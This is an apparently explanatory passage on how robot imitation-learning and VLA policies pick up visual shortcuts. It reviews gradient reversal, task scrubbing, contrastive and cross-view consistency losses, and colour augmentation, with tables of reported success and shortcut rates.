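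Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, did both in one training step by putting a gradient reversal layer R between the encoder and the classifier:

R(x) = x, dR/dx = −λI.

The gradient reversal layer passes features from the encoder to the classifier unchanged. During backpropagation, it multiplies the gradient of the classifier's loss by −λ before that gradient reaches the encoder. The classifier's weights therefore get the normal update, while the encoder's weights get the reversed one. The gradient of the action loss reaches the encoder with its usual sign. The robot doesn't need the classifier after training.

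For example, let the encoder output the single number bv, where v is +1 for wood and −1 for blue cloth. The classifier multiplies this number by c and predicts wood if the result is positive. The weights b and c both start at 1, the loss is cross-entropy, and λ and the step size are 1.

| Step | Encoder weight b | Classifier weight c | Classifier's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | right |
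| 1 | 0.73 | 1.27 | right |
| 2 | 0.37 | 1.48 | right |
| 3 | −0.17 | 1.61 | wrong |
| 4 | −1.08 | 1.52 | wrong |
| 5 | −2.36 | 0.61 | wrong |
| 6 | −2.85 | −1.29 | right |

In every row, the feature still reveals the table. The sign that stands for wood changes, and the classifier is wrong until it adjusts. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) describes the intended outcome, in which training settles on features that are useful for the main task but no longer distinguish the groups. Training in the example, which leaves out the action loss, doesn't settle.

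### Policies that copy their previous action

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) used an adversary to discourage policies from copying their own previous actions, a problem seen in the causal confusion experiments. In the paper's example, a policy that keeps repeating its last action brakes at a red light and never drives off.

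They studied this in six simulated robots whose policies received the joint positions at two successive moments. A policy needs both positions to work out speeds, but it can also use them to recover the previous action. In all six tasks, past actions predicted the next action better for the cloned policy than for the expert.

Editing backgrounds can't remove this shortcut. The cue is the robot's own movement, which a policy can detect by comparing two frames. The editor preserves the robot's pixels and the recorded actions, so every edited copy has the same correlation between consecutive actions. Removing the earlier frame would stop the policy from using this correlation, but would also remove information about speed.

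Wen and colleagues had the adversary predict the previous action a_{t−1} from both the features e_t and the next action a_t. The encoder maximises H(a_{t−1} | e_t, a_t), which encourages it to remove only the information about a_{t−1} that a_t doesn't already contain. If the adversary received only e_t, the encoder would be trained to remove all information about a_{t−1}, and because successive actions are so alike, the features would then contain little information about a_t either. Wen and colleagues also used an information bottleneck, which adds noise and penalises detail, to limit how much information the features could carry.

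| Average reward | Cloning from two moments | Adversary without a_t | Adversary with a_t | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,750 | 1,629 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| HalfCheetah | 820 | 795 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Hopper | 293 | 322 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 565 | 607 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −64 | −55 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2D | 592 | 1,310 | 1,296 | 2,428 |

Both adversaries in the table include the bottleneck. The bottleneck alone reached a reward of 1,260 on HalfCheetah, so the adversary added nothing there, but it reached only 473 on Hopper. The adversary with a_t and no bottleneck had about ten times the error of plain cloning on held-out Hopper demonstrations, yet it raised the reward from 293 to 683. Choosing between these two by validation loss would therefore have selected the worse policy. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their method had not yet significantly improved results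 with camera images.

Giving the adversary the action would not help with the cloth. In the original recordings, once the arm is heading for a tray, its direction already reveals the table, so the encoder has no excess information to remove.

Self-copying is still a concern in driving. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (Zhou, Shi and Li, 2025) used something like a crossed test, keeping the first second of a recorded drive and changing the destination. An imitation-trained planner reached 51% of the original destinations but only 31% of the enlarged set, even though it could choose whichever of its predicted paths ended nearest the goal. Some of the new destinations may be harder to reach. Adding reinforcement learning raised the rate to 50%, but collisions rose from 16% to 22% and departures from the road from 9% to 27%.

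### Task scrubbing

Gerigk and colleagues applied gradient reversal to VLAs in October 2026 and called the method task scrubbing. Their classifier predicts the task instead of the cue. The two labels coincide in the cup recordings, but using the task label doesn't require knowing which cue the policy might use.

The classifier receives the average of the image features just before they enter the language model or action network. The total loss is

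L = L_action + w L_task,

where L_task is the classifier's cross-entropy and w sets its weight. SmolVLA normally keeps its visual encoder fixed, which would leave the reversed gradient nothing to change, so the researchers added a small trainable layer whose contribution starts at zero.

The first test of the method used two LIBERO tasks, each recorded from its own camera viewpoint. The table gives averages over three training runs, first without task scrubbing and then with it. Each run had 40 trials for each of the four pairings of task and viewpoint.

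| Model | Success in crossed test | Shortcut rate | ID success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
| SmolVLA, older vision-language model | 4% → 64% | 45% → 0% | 37% → 66% |
| SmolVLA, untrained action expert | 4% → 64% | 17% → 0% | 34% → 66% |
| MiniVLA | 0% → 26% | 100% → 0% | 50% → 44% |
| π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

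Without scrubbing, shortcut rates on these demonstrations ranged from 0% to 100% across models, and neither size nor general ability explains the difference. SmolVLA never took the shortcut, though it is much smaller than π0 and π0.5. A SmolVLA variant built on Qwen2.5-VL, the vision-language model with the best average benchmark scores of those tested, often took it. Although SmolVLA avoided the shortcut, it succeeded in only 10% of crossed trials.

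Scrubbing worked on π0.5 in two of the three runs, but the shortcut rate stayed at about 90% in the third. Average success on the original pairings fell by 21 points.

In a second simulated test, a two-armed robot put a cube on a left or right mat, and the background colour was correlated with the side. With scrubbing, success in the crossed test rose from 0% to 62% for π0, from 5% to 86% for SmolVLA, and from 0% to 39% for π0.5. The shortcut rate for π0.5 was also 39% and varied little between runs, so scrubbing seems to have left part of the shortcut in every run. π0.5's in-distribution success fell from 97% to 57%.

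The test on a physical robot resembles the example of the cup and the cloth. A two-armed robot put a cup on the left or right target as instructed. In the demonstrations, the purple cup always went left and the green cup right. In a second version, a blue towel also lay in the background whenever the purple cup went left. Each task had 100 recorded demonstrations, and each pairing had 20 trials.

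| Cue | Model | Success in crossed test | Shortcut rate | ID success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup colour | SmolVLA | 77.5% → 95% | 0% → 2.5% | 95% → 95% |
| Cup colour | SmolVLA, older vision-language model | 57.5% → 87.5% | 17.5% → 0% | 95% → 90% |
| Colour and towel | SmolVLA | 47.5% → 92.5% | 27.5% → 0% | 100% → 97.5% |
| Colour and towel | SmolVLA, older vision-language model | 0% → 100% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 97.5% |

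Each row compares only one training run with another, and runs can differ a lot, as they did for π0.5. Still, the change from 0 to 40 successes in 40 crossed trials is the clearest case described here of removing a shortcut on a physical robot, and it required no new images.

### Action margin and language share

Gerigk and colleagues also devised two measures that need no robot trials. Both use h, the average of the network's last internal representations of the action, computed from the first frame of each demonstration.

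The action margin compares h for a crossed input with two reference points. For "right tray" on blue cloth, c_task is the average h for "right tray" on wood, which shares the instruction, and c_cue is the average for "left tray" on blue cloth, which shares the table. The margin is

m = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖.

The margin is −1 if h equals c_task and +1 if it equals c_cue. The linear policy from the earlier cup example output 0.1u + 0.3v, where u was ±1 for the instruction and v was ±3 for the table. If h is this output, then for "right tray" on blue cloth c_task is 1, c_cue is −1 and h is −0.8. The margin is (1.8 − 0.2)/2 = 0.8, so the policy mostly follows the table. Across 21 combinations of model and camera separation, those with higher margins tended to have higher shortcut rates (a rank correlation of 0.83). A team can calculate the margin from its existing recordings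 by pairing each image with the other instruction.

Language share compares two changes. S_L is how far h moves along the line between the two reference points when only the instruction changes, and S_V is how far it moves when only the visual cue changes. Then

language share = |S_L| / (|S_L| + |S_V|).

In the linear policy, changing the instruction moves the output by 0.2 and changing the table moves it by 1.8, so the language share is 0.1. The VLAs' language share stayed low or fell during ordinary training and rose sharply with task scrubbing.

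The researchers blocked the action representation from attending to the image at one layer at a time to see where the cue enters. In the early layers, attention to the image moved the representation towards the cue. In SmolVLA, attention to the instruction reversed this shift in later layers, but in models prone to the shortcut, the reversal was weak or attention to the instruction also moved the representation towards the cue.

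Task scrubbing does not erase the cue. The classifier's accuracy fell to chance or below during training, but new classifiers trained on the finished policies' image features could still identify the task. Accuracy below chance would be expected if the features kept changing their meaning, as in the example with b and c. Gerigk and colleagues conclude that the action network comes to rely on the instruction because its meaning stays fixed. If they are right, training the policy further without scrubbing might bring the shortcut back, since the features would stop shifting, but they did not test this.

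They also tried a more direct method, penalising the average attention from the action to the image. This worked almost as well as scrubbing for two SmolVLA models. For π0, it left a shortcut rate of 68% and a crossed success rate of 3%, compared with 0% and 48% with scrubbing. For π0.5, the shortcut rate stayed at 79%. Attention is therefore a poor guide to what controls the action. The result is also evidence against using language share as a measure, because the penalty raised it above 90% in every model tested, including π0 and π0.5.

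In practice, w is hard to choose. The values ranged from 0.175 to 12, and the researchers picked each one partly by its results in a single run of the crossed test, so the simulated results may be somewhat optimistic. The physical robot's results are more convincing because it used the weights from LIBERO without further adjustment. There is no reliable way yet to set w from ID data alone, although the action margin might help because it needs only recorded images.

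All the experiments involved two tasks with the same objects in view, and each demonstration needed a task label. In a dataset with hundreds of tasks, much of the visual information that identifies a task is also relevant to performing it. For example, an open drawer narrows down the possible tasks, but the robot also has to know that the drawer is open. A classifier that predicts the task can't separate these two uses of the same information.

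### Contrastive training

A contrastive loss states directly which images should have similar features. *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization*, published in December 2025, combines behavioural cloning with such a loss. If x and x′ show the same state from different cameras, or with different lighting or clutter, the loss is

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖².

If x and y show different states, it is

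max(0, 0.5 − ‖f(x) − f(y)‖²),

which is zero once their features are far enough apart. Without this second term, the network could give every image the same features. The pairs don't need recorded actions, so they can come from motionless scenes, both simulated and real.

Contrastive training can create its own shortcut. If every pair of different states combines an image from Monday with one from Tuesday, the network can tell them apart by the cloth alone, and the loss rewards it for representing the cloth. The method reduces this risk by drawing half of each batch from the same task or, for the DROID dataset, from the same scene. For the cup, the team would also need pairs that show the same state on both tables, which it could create with an image editor.

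The researchers recorded 200 demonstrations for each of three real tasks, such as putting a pen in a cup, and moved the cameras after every ten. With new viewpoints, distractors and lighting, their full method succeeded about 40 percentage points more often than behavioural cloning and more than 18 points more often than training with generated images. The generated images covered viewpoints rotated by up to about 30 degrees but failed beyond that.

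Those comparisons mix the effect of the loss with that of extra data. A further experiment on two tasks trained both methods on the same DROID recordings. With new viewpoints, ordinary training on the combined data succeeded in about 20% to 30% of trials, and invariance co-training in 60% and 70%. With distractors, invariance co-training's success rate was 20 percentage points higher. Because both methods used the same data, these gains came from the training losses, though their size is uncertain with 20 trials per condition.

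Besides the contrastive term, those losses included tasks in which the network had to predict how the camera had moved between two images and where the important objects were. Removing these tasks lowered the success rate by 25 points for new viewpoints and 32.5 points for distractors. Using them without the contrastive term gave a success rate of only about 10% to 15%.

RoboAug applies a contrastive loss to single objects. Wang and colleagues black out everything except one object and compute normalised features u for the result. For a cut-out i and another cut-out p of the same object, the loss is

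−log [exp(u_i·u_p/τ) / Σ_j exp(u_i·u_j/τ)],

averaged over all such pairs. The sum includes every other cut-out in the batch, and τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar ones. The loss is low when cut-outs of the same object resemble one another more than they resemble other objects.

Wang and colleagues added this loss to five sets of training images and tested one task on each of three robots, with new backgrounds, lighting and distractors:

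| Training images | Success without contrastive loss | Success with contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 13% | 21% |
| Originals and random textures | 21% | 24% |
| Originals and RoboEngine backgrounds | 28% | 32% |
| Originals and GenAug edits | 34% | 39% |
| Originals and RoboAug backgrounds | 46% | 56% |

The loss helped in every row of the table, but by less than RoboAug's backgrounds, which alone raised success from 13% to 46%. Each policy learned a single task, so neither gain shows that a policy stopped relying on a shortcut.

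RoboAug also uses the features of the full image to weight different parts of each cut-out. In a separate experiment on two tasks, removing this weighting lowered success from 68% to 15%, well below the 55% reached by training with the backgrounds but without the contrastive loss. One possible reason is that the loss encourages similar features wherever the object lies, while the robot's actions depend on the object's position. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that small cut-outs keep too little spatial detail.

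### Comparing actions instead of features

A loss can also require the same action for two views and leave the features free. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models*, tested this on a model that predicts both the robot's actions and the next camera image. They rendered 583,648 pairs of views of the same simulated moments and trained two policies on all of them. The only difference was a penalty on disagreement between the actions and other outputs that should not depend on the camera. For two predictions D₀ and D₁ of the same correct action a, the loss is

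½(D₀ − a)² + ½(D₁ − a)² + λ(D₀ − D₁)².

This equals (D̄ − a)² + (1 + 4λ)δ², where D̄ is the average prediction and δ is half the difference between the two predictions. They set λ = 2, so disagreement counts nine times as much as it would without the penalty.

When the camera circled further around the scene than in any training view, the penalty raised success from 63.8% to 76.0%, and by 15.5 points in a second pair of training runs. It didn't help in gaps between trained viewpoints (−1.2 and −4.3 points). Because the policies with and without the penalty used the same images, this is the clearest evidence that such a loss can improve on what the data alone achieves, although all the tests were simulated.

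Huang and colleagues left out the wrist camera because it can hide a policy's sensitivity to the main camera. With both cameras, an existing policy succeeded in 80.5% of trials with changed viewpoints. It still succeeded in 66.6% with the main camera blacked out, but only 0.2% with the wrist camera blacked out. A high success rate with changed viewpoints may therefore mean only that the policy hardly uses the main camera.

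A recorded cup scene and a copy edited to show the other table would also form a pair. But if both have the instruction "left tray", a policy that follows the table in real images and the instruction in edited ones goes left both times and avoids the penalty. If both had the instruction "right tray", the same policy would go left on the real blue cloth and right on the edited wood, and would incur the penalty. The penalty needs no recorded action, so a team could apply it to existing images. None of these papers tests the idea.

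### When invariance removes what the action needs

Camera angle is irrelevant to which tray the robot should choose, but the robot needs it to reach the tray. Suppose a camera looks straight down and the cup appears to the right of the gripper. In one camera orientation, the arm has to move right. With the camera turned 90 degrees, the same image can require the arm to move forward. A policy cannot choose correctly between these actions using features that contain no information about the viewpoint.

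*Do You Know Where Your Camera Is? (2025)* argues that to work from new viewpoints, a policy needs the camera's position relative to the robot, and supplies that position as an extra input for every pixel. Invariance co-training preserves some of this information by training the network to predict camera movement.

A policy can use the camera's position as a shortcut. *Observer-Actor (2025)* compares two ways of handling that position in a robot system that chooses its own viewpoint. The system succeeded in 1 of 10 trials with a mug and none with a hammer when it took the camera's position as an input and expressed actions relative to the robot. It succeeded in 6 trials with the mug and 4 with the hammer when it expressed actions relative to the camera. But if the training viewpoints were too similar, the policy could rely on the camera's position and ignore the images.

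Huang and colleagues calculated the damage from applying their penalty to an output that should change with the camera. If the correct values for two views are u₀ and u₁, the best predictions differ by only

(u₀ − u₁) / (1 + 4λ).

Suppose the cup should appear at pixel 10 in one predicted image and pixel 20 in the other. With λ = 2, the formula gives 14.4 and 15.6 instead. A small network trained on artificial data closely matched the formula. In the full model, the predicted images blurred towards an average of the two views.

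Even the penalty on actions alone lowered success on some tasks. At the unfamiliar camera angles, it raised success by 40.8 points on tasks that test spatial arrangement but lowered it by 11.6 points on tasks that test different objects. When the camera was both far around the scene and unusually high, success on the object tasks fell by 40.4 points. Huang and colleagues suggest that the penalty helps the gripper reach the right place but doesn't help with the fine geometry of a grasp.

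The clearest example on a physical robot involves colour. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, trained SmolVLA with strong random changes in colour, brightness and sharpness to protect it against coloured spotlights. This seemed to work in simulation. On one group of LIBERO tasks, the worst spotlight they found reduced the success rate from 81.2% to zero for the policy trained without these changes, but only from 79.4% to 78.8% for the policy trained with them. The second policy also did as well on greyscale images as on colour ones, so it had stopped using colour.

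A real arm then had to pick up either a red or a blue ball. Under normal lighting, its success rate was 78.8% without the random changes and 48.8% with them. With the changes, the arm succeeded in 39 of 80 trials, and 37 of its 41 failures involved the wrong ball, so its choice of ball was close to chance.

Leaving hue unchanged while varying the other properties raised success to 95.0%, and to 88.8% under the spotlight. Hue-preserving augmentation helped π0.5 only slightly, with success at 47.5% without augmentation and 51.3% with it. Even without augmentation, most of π0.5's failures involved picking up the wrong ball, which Watanabe and colleagues attribute to its pretraining.
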